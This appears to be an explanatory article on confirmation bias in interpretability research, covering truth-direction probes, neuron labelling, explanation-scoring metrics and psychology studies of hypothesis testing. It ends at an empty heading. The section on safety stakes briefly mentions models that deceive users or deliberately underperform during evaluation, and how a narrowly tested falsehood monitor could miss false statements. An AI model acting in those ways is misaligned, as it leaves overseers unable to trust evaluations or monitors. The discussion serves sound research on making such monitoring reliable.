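# Confirmation bias in interpretability research and the use of rival hypotheses

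## Interpretability claims and how confirmation bias affects them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what the parts of a neural network respond to and how they combine to produce an answer. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, rather than writing the network's inner workings by hand, so researchers then have to work out what the network is doing. An interpretability claim is a statement about what some part of a network represents or computes.

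Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or report evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. Interpretability researchers usually test their own explanations, so this bias can easily affect their work. One proposed remedy is to test the researcher's favoured hypothesis against rival hypotheses, which are other explanations that would also account for the results so far.

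### The basic tools

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers that a part of the network outputs for a given input are its activations. Each layer updates a list of numbers that Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, describes as an internal summary of the text so far. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in 4,096-dimensional space and ask whether the points for one kind of sentence are separate from the points for another.

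Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with true and false sentences. They gave models from Meta's older LLaMA-2 family simple statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" and recorded the activations over the punctuation mark at the end. On a two-dimensional plot the true statements separated visibly from the false ones. An arrow from the average true statement to the average false one marks a direction in the space, and the interpretability claim is that the activations lie further along this direction when the model represents a statement as false. (Marks and Tegmark draw the arrow the other way round, which makes no difference here.)

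A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one number as its activation. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction represents, in this case the falsehood of a statement. Researchers began using directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains this in its review of research on the mechanisms behind a network's behaviour.

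A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark found that, in the two larger models they tested, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

Researchers have to choose a property before they can train a probe for it, but they can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that its middle layer has many more units than the layers of the model under study. People or other language models then label each unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If a unit activated at the end of false sentences, they would probably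 label it "false statement".

Two further tools change the network while it runs. Ablation means removing or zeroing a component to see what changes. Activation patching means replacing an activation with one from another input. Marks and Tegmark wrote a prompt that ends "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and a second version with Toronto in place of Chicago. They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran it repeatedly on the Chicago prompt, swapping in one saved activation each time, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Three groups of activations had a large effect. One probably represented the city itself and another already contained the model's answer. They looked for a representation of truth in the group between these two, at the end of the statement.

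A circuit is a set of components and connections proposed to carry out one task inside a network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes activation patching as the tool behind most methods for finding circuits. To propose a circuit for the Chicago example, a researcher would have to identify which components recall Chicago's country, which compare it with the country in the sentence, and which write the verdict along the falsehood direction. Such a proposal would claim much more than Marks and Tegmark did.

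### Three strengths of claim

When a researcher says that a direction in a model "represents falsehood", the weakest reading is that someone could use the activations to tell false statements from true ones. A good probe is enough to show this, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their training task did not require. Sharkey and colleagues advise using probes only to generate hypotheses.

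A stronger reading is that changing the component changes the output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by shifting the activations of false statements along the direction they had identified. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for shifting false statements towards TRUE and 0.97 for shifting true statements towards FALSE.

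The strongest reading is that the component performs a named operation, in this case storing the model's verdict on whether a statement is true, rather than something correlated with truth. A successful intervention does not establish this. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from text unrelated to facts, by comparing passages that end in a likely word with passages that end in an unlikely one. This direction detected truth poorly, on some datasets worse than chance, yet shifting false statements along it in the same model scored 0.70. They suggest this is because truth and likelihood are almost perfectly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish vocabulary statements they used for this test. A shift that flips the answer could therefore mean that the direction carries plausibility rather than truth. The truth directions did score higher in most comparisons, which is some evidence that they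 carry truth, but Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed".

Networks also adapt to interventions. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later components partly compensated for the ablated ones, so the measured effect reflects both the loss of a component and the response of the rest of the network. They argue that to establish a component's role, a researcher should state the operation, then derive which downstream quantities should change and which should not.

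*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, draws much the same distinctions. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, help to steer it, or represent the model's own estimate of it, and each of these claims needs a different test. Researchers often use evidence for one claim to support another. Sharkey and colleagues say it is regrettably common in this research to conflate hypotheses with conclusions.

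### What counts as confirmation bias

The bias can enter when a researcher chooses tests, when she reads the results and when she reports them.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of language models that have to discover hidden rules, separates bias in selecting evidence from bias in interpreting it. Selection comes first, and the falsehood direction shows how much it can matter. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of that kind. On statements containing "not", the same probes got almost every comparison backwards between layers 4 and 10, rating false statements as true and true ones as false. Vicidomini saw the same flip in a much smaller model, where the chance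 that a true statement outscored a false one was 0.981 for plain sentences and 0.079 for negated ones (guessing would give 0.5). A researcher who liked the falsehood hypothesis and tested it only on more plain sentences would have seen only results that supported it.

Confirmation bias also affects how researchers read their results. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), a guide for computer scientists, gives the example of a team that changes a system and expects it to run faster. The team accepts the measurements if they agree, but rechecks every step of the experiment for mistakes if the system runs slower. It should check both results this carefully. *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about artificial general intelligence, cites the psychologist Raymond Nickerson's 1998 review for the more general point that people criticise evidence against their hypothesis more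 harshly than evidence for it, and may pay little attention to competing explanations.

When reporting results, a researcher with a dozen plots can publish only the three in which true and false statements separate cleanly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that inspecting pictures by eye leads to cherry-picking, "intentionally or unintentionally".

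A researcher who commits fraud invents or hides results knowing that they mislead, whereas one with confirmation bias believes what she publishes. The published figure may look identical in both cases, so readers can seldom tell them apart from the paper alone. Over many studies, honest errors such as a mislabelled dataset or a bug in the code should hurt a favoured explanation about as often as they help it. Uneven checking leaves more of the errors that help, because the researcher looks for bugs when a result contradicts her explanation but not when it supports it.

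An overturned claim does not by itself prove bias. Marks and Tegmark tested their hypothesis on negated statements and on likely but meaningless text, either of which could have refuted it. They published the awkward results, including plots in which statements and their negations separated along quite different directions.

### Why the field is exposed

Every science has to cope with confirmation bias, but interpretability also has problems of its own. One is that researchers usually have no known answer to check their explanations against. Chemists can eventually test a guess about a compound with an independent measurement, but nobody knows the true mechanism behind most behaviours of a large model. The exceptions are toy networks whose weights somebody wrote by hand or compiled from a known program. Human intuition is a weak substitute for a known mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues describe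 a small network trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), where a person might expect something like carrying digits. The network had instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

A single study also involves many choices. Leavitt and Morcos borrow the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions such as which observations to exclude and which conditions to compare. In interpretability, these choices include the layer, the token, the prompt and the measure of success. Findings by Poulis and colleagues suggest that the choice of layer alone could lead careful researchers to different accounts of how the same model represents truth. They measured how much of the difference between true and false statements lay along a general truth direction, and how much lay along a direction that reverses when the sentence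 contains "not". At layer 7, the share along the reversing direction was larger, at 0.38 compared with about 0.1. The two were about equal at layer 12, which an earlier paper by Bürger and colleagues had examined, and the share along the general direction was larger in the middle layers.

Smaller choices can also affect results. Vicidomini, an independent researcher who works with small models, compared sentences with and without a final full stop. Without one, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false. Removing the full stop reduced the average advantage of a full probe over a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016, so a single direction seemed enough to capture truth. Vicidomini attributes this to the measurement picking up the identity of the word.

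Findings about circuits can also depend on how the analysis is done. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and concluded that circuit-level evidence does not hold up when those choices change. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends that researchers report when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. Researchers could therefore pick the settings that suit them without noticing and without breaking any rule, although this evidence does not show that they do.

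Pictures and labels can strengthen confirmation bias. Leavitt and Morcos write that an evocative graphic can make readers feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the graphic is faithful, and they ask researchers to start from falsifiable hypotheses. Marks and Tegmark mention "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, as a property other than truth that a direction might track. "Truth direction" is a more exciting name, and once it is in the title, it is hard to read the plots any other way. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset their example sentences came from.

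Finally, the person who proposes an explanation usually decides when it has passed. According to Sharkey and colleagues, circuit researchers guess by intuition what a component does, design custom experiments, and revise the guess, repeating the process until they are satisfied. Papers usually present only the final description. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) call for interpretability papers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They audited ten well-known papers and found none with a test that could have counted against such an assumption, though three had a partial check. The sample includes some of the field's most influential work, but it was small and hand-picked, and only one person coded it, so the audit is weak evidence of how common the omission is.

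### What depends on the answer

Much of the case for interpretability concerns safety. Behavioural tests may miss a model that deceives its users or deliberately underperforms during evaluation. Sharkey and colleagues discuss auditing models' internals for signs of such behaviour, monitoring their activations in use, and citing the results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Explanation Multiplicity* traces the effects of its seven choices on a statement for a regulator, where an unstable explanation can do more harm than in a journal.

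Weak claims can still be useful if everyone treats them as weak. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a detector that merely correlates with deception could flag cases for a closer look, even if it also flags text that only mentions deception. It becomes dangerous when a developer believes the stronger claim. For example, a monitor for false statements built on layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would look almost flawless if tested only on plain affirmative sentences. Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that it would miss the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France" and flag the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

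## How people test hypotheses they favour

A researcher who tests a falsehood direction only on plain affirmative sentences makes a mistake that psychologists have studied since 1960. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and Wason told them only whether each set fitted the rule. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

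The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule and one never announced anything. The most common wrong answer was "increasing in intervals of two". One first-year student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, heard "yes" each time, and announced that you add two to each number to get the next. All four were positive tests, meaning tests of cases that fit her hypothesis.

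For each student, Wason calculated the ratio of number sets that were incompatible with the reasons the student had given so far to sets that were compatible. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six students whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 among the 22 whose first was wrong. The successful students also tried more sets before announcing a rule, an average of 8 compared with about 3.7. In 18 of the 22 wrong announcements, the rule still included the student's reason for choosing the first set.

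After Wason told a student that an announced rule was wrong, the next set of numbers the student tried still fitted that rule more than half the time. The student who had added two then announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two, and later that the gaps between neighbouring numbers are equal. Her examples could not have distinguished these two rules. Wason compared this kind of rewording to magical thinking, in which people assume that a failed spell was mispronounced.

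A student could discover that her rule was wrong, without first thinking of a better one, by trying numbers that broke it, such as 2 4 7, and seeing if the answer was still yes. Many students could do this once they knew they were wrong, since ten of the 13 who announced exactly one wrong rule got the right one at their next attempt. They knew because Wason told them, but he remarked that in real life no authority tells us whether our inferences are right.

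The sample was small, but other experimenters have found the same preference for positive tests in many versions of the task, and researchers have since given it to language models. Researchers disagree more about what the preference implies about human reasoning. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), for example, used number-rule experiments to argue for alternatives to the confirmation-bias account.

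### When positive tests can refute a hypothesis

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that positive testing failed in Wason's task because of how he had designed it. They compared the set of cases that fit the tester's hypothesis with the set of cases that really have the property. A positive test picks a case that fits the hypothesis, and a negative test picks one that doesn't. Which kind of test can refute the hypothesis depends on how the two sets overlap, as the table shows for a student who believes the rule is "increasing by two".

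| True rule | The hypothesis is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | No | Yes (2 4 7 fits) |
| Three even numbers | partly overlapping | Yes (1 3 5 fails) | Yes (4 6 2 fits) |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | Yes (1 3 5 fails) | No |
| Increasing by two | correct | No | No |

Wason's students were in the situation described in the first row, but had no way of knowing it. A student in the third row's situation who tried only negative tests would have been just as unable to discover that their hypothesis was wrong. Klayman and Ha concluded that advice to "seek disconfirmation" confuses testing cases that the hypothesis excludes with testing cases that are likely to prove it wrong.

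They also showed that positive tests are often the better bet. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Then

chance that a positive test refutes ÷ chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − p) ÷ p

Positive tests are more likely than negative tests to find an error when the thing being explained occurs in fewer than half of cases. Suppose that a neuron activates on 100 of 1,000 sentences, and that a researcher's description of it also fits 100 sentences, 80 of which activate the neuron. If she tests a sentence that fits her description, she has a 20 in 100 chance of finding an error. If she tests one that doesn't fit, her chance is 20 in 900, or one-ninth as high.

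A researcher who tests her description of a neuron only on examples that fit it can't discover that the description is too narrow. If she thinks the neuron responds to cities and it actually responds to all place names, every city she tries will activate it. Labelling a neuron from the sentences that activate it most has the opposite weakness. She can discover that her label is too narrow, because some of those sentences won't fit it, but not that it is too broad. If the neuron responds only to European countries and she labels it "countries", every sentence on her list will fit the label.

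Positive tests could also have exposed the reversal that Poulis and colleagues found in the early layers. Under the falsehood hypothesis, "The city of Paris is not in France" should score as false, so trying that sentence is a positive test. A researcher who missed the reversal would have erred by drawing all her positive tests from a narrow range of the cases the hypothesis covers.

Wason's answers were always accurate, but real experiments have errors. Klayman and Ha extended their analysis to this case and found that a single contrary result is some evidence against a hypothesis but does not disprove it, and a favourable result is some evidence for it. Researchers therefore need a way to measure how much evidence a result provides.

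### Asking for half of the likelihood ratio

The standard measure compares how well two hypotheses predict the same result:

likelihood ratio = P(result | favoured hypothesis) ÷ P(result | rival hypothesis)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the favoured hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the favoured hypothesis against its rival after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 5 multiplies the odds by five, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the result was very probable under the favoured hypothesis.

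In experiments that Klayman and Ha discuss, people who want to know whether a stranger is an extrovert often choose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party. Introverts can answer this about as well as extroverts, so a good answer is only weak evidence of extroversion (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Similarly, shifting a model's activations along Marks and Tegmark's likelihood direction had much the same effect as shifting them along the truth direction, so a changed answer is only weak evidence that the truth direction represents truth rather than plausibility.

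In 1979 Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo reported that people seldom ask how likely the evidence would be if the rival hypothesis were true. They coined the word pseudodiagnosticity for choosing information that cannot separate two hypotheses and then drawing a conclusion from it. Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues repeated the finding with 167 students in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (1981). The students imagined that they had found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle, and that it came from either Coral Island or Shell Island. Four percentages were hidden under stickers, and the students could peel off two.

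| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Pots with wide mouths | 61% | 66% |
| Pots with curved handles | 52% | 58% |

A student who peeled off both Coral stickers saw that most Coral pots had wide mouths and most had curved handles, and would probably choose Coral. But both features favour Shell. To find this out, she had to compare the islands on one feature, and only 20% of the control group did so on the first problem. By the fourth, after learning whether each answer was right, 33% did. All of the other 67% still drew a conclusion. Lucky guesses reinforced the mistake. On the third problem, 41 control students named the right island despite choosing a pair of stickers that didn't allow this comparison, and all 41 chose the same kind of pair again.

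Training in diagnosis didn't reliably lead people to check the rival hypothesis either. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, describe an experiment in which 65 advanced medical students had to decide between two invented diseases. They learned that 84% of patients with disease A had a rash, and could ask for one more number. To judge whether a rash pointed to A or B, they needed the share of patients with disease B who had one. Eleven of the 65 asked for the number they needed on both of the problems they saw.

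The same paper also reviews experiments that showed people the probability of every feature under both hypotheses. People then picked the features that best separated the two. For example, they preferred to ask about a feature found in 10% of one imaginary species and 50% of the other, rather than one found in 28% and 32%. People apparently see the value of the probability under the rival hypothesis when it is shown to them, but they don't look for it when it is missing.

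Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, dispute that the usual choice is a mistake. They assume that people want to name the right hypothesis, and argue that a number about the favoured hypothesis can help them do so even when no ratio is complete. The medical problem illustrates this if both diseases are equally common, the patient's two symptoms are independent within each disease, and every unknown percentage is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. A student who knows only the 84% and chooses disease A will be right about 63% of the time. Asking how common the rash is in disease B raises her expected success to only 64%, because few of the possible answers would change her mind. Asking instead how common the second symptom is in disease A raises it to 68%.

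If the first number is low, the advantage reverses. With 35% in place of 84%, the question about disease B is better, at 66% compared with 62%. In an experiment that used 35% as the first number, most people asked about the other hypothesis. Crupi and colleagues conclude that these experiments can't distinguish a sensible strategy from a biased one, not that people reason perfectly.

Their objection weakens the case that people are irrational, but it does little to excuse interpretability researchers. The students could ask for only one or two numbers and knew nothing about the rest. A researcher with access to the network can usually estimate the denominator directly by running the same test on a rival direction or a different set of sentences.

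### Judging evidence by its conclusion

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment. They showed them two purported studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found the results and procedures of the study that supported their view more convincing. Both also reported holding their original views more strongly afterward, although they had read the same mixed evidence.

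Later studies support the finding that people favour evidence for their own side more clearly than the finding that their attitudes polarize. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found that people substantially favoured essays on their own side. They also found polarization on capital punishment in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed, but those reports may not match how much the attitudes really changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguished people who moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one from people who started neutral and formed a view, and concluded that the first kind of movement is real but infrequent.

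*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) presents three large survey experiments. One followed the 1979 procedure but randomly varied which reports on capital punishment people read. Each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for their background and earlier views, even though conservatives had started with the strongest belief in it. Each report in favour raised liberals' belief by 0.30 points. No political group in the three experiments moved away from the evidence it read. People can therefore judge an unwelcome study harshly and still learn something from it. For research, the harsh judgement is the greater worry, because it affects which results a scientist rechecks, publishes or recommends.

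Scientists also favour evidence that fits their views. Michael Mahoney, in *Publication Prejudices* (1977), sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript with identical procedures but different results. Reviewers judged the manuscript more harshly when its results contradicted their theoretical outlook. They also agreed poorly with one another, which suggests that peer review is imprecise as well as biased.

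Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) tested advanced science students, and then practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over parapsychology. Both groups rated reports that agreed with their beliefs as better research. The effect was larger for broad judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. A report's conclusion apparently influences reviewers less when they have to answer narrow questions.

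### Shared data, different findings

Laboratory experiments can more easily examine how people judge someone else's study than how they produce their own. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (George Borjas and Nate Breznau, 2024) examines how researchers produce studies, using data from a rare experiment. The organisers gave 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, the same data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social welfare programmes. They had asked the researchers beforehand for their views on immigration policy.

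The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models of immigration's effect on support for welfare, with results that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it. Borjas and Breznau traced this difference to how the teams set up their analyses. Teams with the strongest views in either direction received lower scores for their methods from other participants.

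This study is closer to interpretability research than any of the laboratory tasks, because the teams had many defensible choices and no known answer. It doesn't prove that the teams' views caused their results. Opinions weren't randomly assigned, so teams with different opinions may also have differed in training or usual methods. Opponents of immigration were a minority, so the comparison depends on relatively few teams.

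In an earlier paper on the same experiment, Breznau and many co-authors (2022) found that prior beliefs and expertise barely predicted the variation in results. More than 90% of the variation remained unexplained even after accounting for the analysis decisions they had coded. The two findings are compatible because researchers' views can shift one group's average result relative to another's while explaining little of the spread among individual statistical models. Knowing a team's opinion would therefore have given only a slight hint of its findings.

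### When it is rational to doubt a surprising result

One explanation for these results is motivated reasoning, in which people want a hypothesis to be true and examine the evidence in ways that favour it. This fits the capital punishment studies well but fits the number and pottery tasks poorly, since participants had no stake in, for example, whether a pot came from Coral Island.

Limited attention better explains people's choices in those tasks. Doherty and colleagues suggested in 1981 that people find it much easier to think about two facts in relation to one hypothesis than about one fact in relation to two. This would also explain why people choose well when they are shown both probabilities. A researcher with no emotional attachment to her explanation could therefore still never ask what a rival hypothesis predicts.

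The third explanation is that people are using what they already know, and sometimes they should. Koehler allowed that judging a study partly by its agreement with prior beliefs may be defensible in Bayesian terms, although he also gave reasons against making this a rule for science. Suppose a researcher has good grounds to be 95% sure of an explanation, and her experiments give the right result nine times out of ten. If one experiment contradicts the explanation, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, so the odds in favour of the explanation fall from 19:1 to 19:9, and she should still be about 68% sure of it. The experiment is more likely to be wrong than the explanation, so she is right to look for a bug.

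The researcher has to lower her confidence from 95% to 68% after the first contradictory result, and should lower it to 19% after a second, independent one. If she finds no fault in the experiment, she can't treat the surprising result as proof that there was one. She also needs to check some of the results that agree with her, because she would otherwise have no reason to look for a bug that produces the expected answer.

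The calculation depends most on how the researcher became 95% sure of her hypothesis. If her confidence rests on twenty successful tests whose results a rival explanation predicts equally well, each test has a likelihood ratio of 1, and together they leave the odds between the two explanations unchanged.

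## Where bias enters an interpretability study

A researcher can follow every rule and still collect twenty successful tests whose results a rival explanation predicts equally well. She makes many choices as she goes from her first idea to the published paper, and the option that favours her explanation is often the easiest or most common.

Suppose a researcher believes that a neuron in a language model represents dates. Her corpus has 100,000 texts, 200 of which contain a date. The neuron fires (its activation rises above zero) on 1,000 texts, but only 100 of these contain a date. The 20 texts that activate it most strongly all contain a date. Her explanation is wrong both because the neuron doesn't fire on half of the texts with dates and because nine-tenths of the texts it does fire on have no date.

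### Choosing examples

Whether she discovers either error depends on which texts she reads.

| Texts she reads | What she will probably see | Dates that don't make it fire | Firing without dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest activations | 20 dates | Hidden | Hidden |
| 20 random date texts | About 10 make it fire | Revealed | Hidden |
| 20 random texts that make it fire | About 2 contain dates | Hidden | Revealed |
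| The 5 strongest activations and 5 random texts from the corpus | 5 dates that make it fire and 5 other texts that don't | Usually hidden | Usually hidden |

Five random texts have about a 95% chance of including none that contradict her explanation, because only 1,000 of the 100,000 texts do, so the mixture in the last row is less balanced than it looks.

Date texts are positive tests, and here they would reveal one of the errors. But if she writes them herself, she will probably copy the format of the dates that gave her the idea, such as "15 September 1940". If the neuron responds to full dates but not to "next Tuesday", every text she writes will make it fire.

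The choice of corpus can also bias an interpretation. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. On Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In online novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who used only the Wikipedia passages might well have concluded that the neuron responds to dates.

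Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron they examined across four collections of sentences. In their pilot experiments, many neurons seemed to have clear meanings on a single collection, but many of those meanings disappeared on a second collection.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives two main reasons why a direction in BERT's activation space can seem to have a single meaning when it doesn't. First, each text collection covers a narrow slice of English and occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region in each collection. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the few sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

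### Choosing the component and layer

A researcher who browses many neurons will probably write about the one with the clearest pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how often people find patterns in randomly selected sentences. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top activations or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets (14%), and only one did in another 11. At that rate, a researcher who looked through 100 meaningless neurons with a colleague could expect both of them to find a pattern in about 14.

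Real top activations gave stronger results, with both annotators finding a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons. But they also found one for 27 of 33 random directions, so a clear pattern was no reason to think a neuron was special. One annotator reported an average of 1.6 patterns per set of sentences and another only 0.56, and Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some patterns came from an annotator's overactive imagination.

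The choice of layer gives the researcher similar freedom, as Poulis and colleagues' measurements of truth directions suggest.

Even when a pattern is real, the network may depend on it very little. Leavitt and Morcos recount the history of the "sentiment neuron". In 2017 Radford and colleagues reported that one neuron in a network trained to predict text tracked whether the text was positive or negative. In 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest ablated the neuron and found that the network could detect and label sentiment almost as well without it. The 2017 finding alone could easily have led readers to conclude that the network stored sentiment in that neuron.

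The ablation suggests that other parts of the network carried enough of the same information to perform the task, so the neuron may still have tracked sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos add that ablating a neuron shows only what happens when a network that learned to work with it loses it, not whether the network needed to develop such a neuron. In a separate study, they trained networks while penalising neurons that responded selectively to one class of input. The networks largely managed without such neurons, and some performed better. However, another 2019 study found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

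A researcher who wants a simple story can choose a neuron because it is easy to describe, then assume it is important for the same reason.

### Choosing the measure

Once the researcher has her neuron, she needs to measure how well "dates" explains it. Researchers use all of the measures below, which give very different scores for the same neuron.

| Measure | What it calculates | Score for "dates" |
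|---|---|---|
| Top activations | Share of the 20 strongest that contain dates | 100% |
| Accuracy | Share of all texts where the explanation predicts correctly whether the neuron fires | 99% |
| Precision | Share of date texts that make it fire | 50% |
| Recall | Share of firing that is on date texts | 10% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 17% |
| Intersection over union | Date texts that make it fire, as a share of texts that contain a date or make it fire | 9% |

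Accuracy is high only because the neuron is silent on most texts. The explanation "this neuron never fires" would also be 99% accurate.

The problem also affects studies of real neurons. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. The scoring texts were five with top activations and five random ones, a mixture that would probably have revealed neither error in the date explanation.

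Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing things each explanation covered, and separately collected sentences that made the neuron fire. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron that supposedly represented days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among the 300, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (correlation −0.1), although a correlation is harder to detect when every explanation has scored at least 0.8.

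Huang and colleagues also replaced neurons' activations with those from other prompts and checked whether the model's answer changed as the explanations implied. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the explanations were a poor guide to which neurons affected the answers.

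Researchers have since added other scores, mostly for sparse autoencoder features. In detection, a language model uses the explanation to sort texts into those that should activate the feature and those that shouldn't. In fuzzing, it classifies marked words within a text by whether they fit the explanation. Purity measures whether the feature's high activations are limited to the concept in the explanation.

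Some of these scores cannot detect a bad explanation. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) took labels showing which inputs contained the concept that best described a neuron, then either removed half of the positive labels at random or added an equal number of wrong ones. These changes imitate explanations that are too narrow or too broad, so a useful score should fall in both cases. Of 18 measures, only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. Scores based only on top activations never fell in the test with added wrong labels. Correlation fell for over 99% of neurons with evenly sampled inputs, but for only about 60% with the mixture of top and random inputs.

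Scores can also depend on luck. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the corpus, the random selection of example texts, the model that wrote the explanations and the phrasing of those explanations. Together these choices changed the scores more than the sparse autoencoder's design did, on all four measures and both models. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the selection of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design for less than 7%.

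Average scores stayed fairly stable, which hid much of this variation. On three of the four measures, the ten best features under one selection of texts overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who presents her ten highest-scoring features may therefore be presenting features that scored well only because of the texts she used. Van der Ben and colleagues tested one layer of each network with a single scoring model, so results might be more stable in other set-ups.

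A high score doesn't require reading the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Most of the activating texts were 17-token excerpts with the strongest activation in the middle. Chen tried a rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked. The rule scored 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5, while language models that read the explanations scored 0.838.

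Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code, and the exact figure depends on that reconstruction. When the marks on non-activating texts were placed at random, the rule scored 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the language models. But another rule that used only the number of marks, which the reconstruction recovers more reliably, still scored 0.969.

This doesn't mean that the language models relied on the middle-token rule, because they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the rule was wrong. On ordinary stretches of text without the positional clue, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real explanations and 0.013 using shuffled ones, so the explanations did contain some information. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best result that a rule can achieve without the explanation.

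Lamsiyah and colleagues list better tests, which try an explanation on new texts that should activate the feature and on "hard negatives", texts that look similar but shouldn't activate it. Other methods check whether the same description fits unrelated features equally well. However, a researcher who prefers an easier score can still cite a published precedent for using it.

### Wording the explanation

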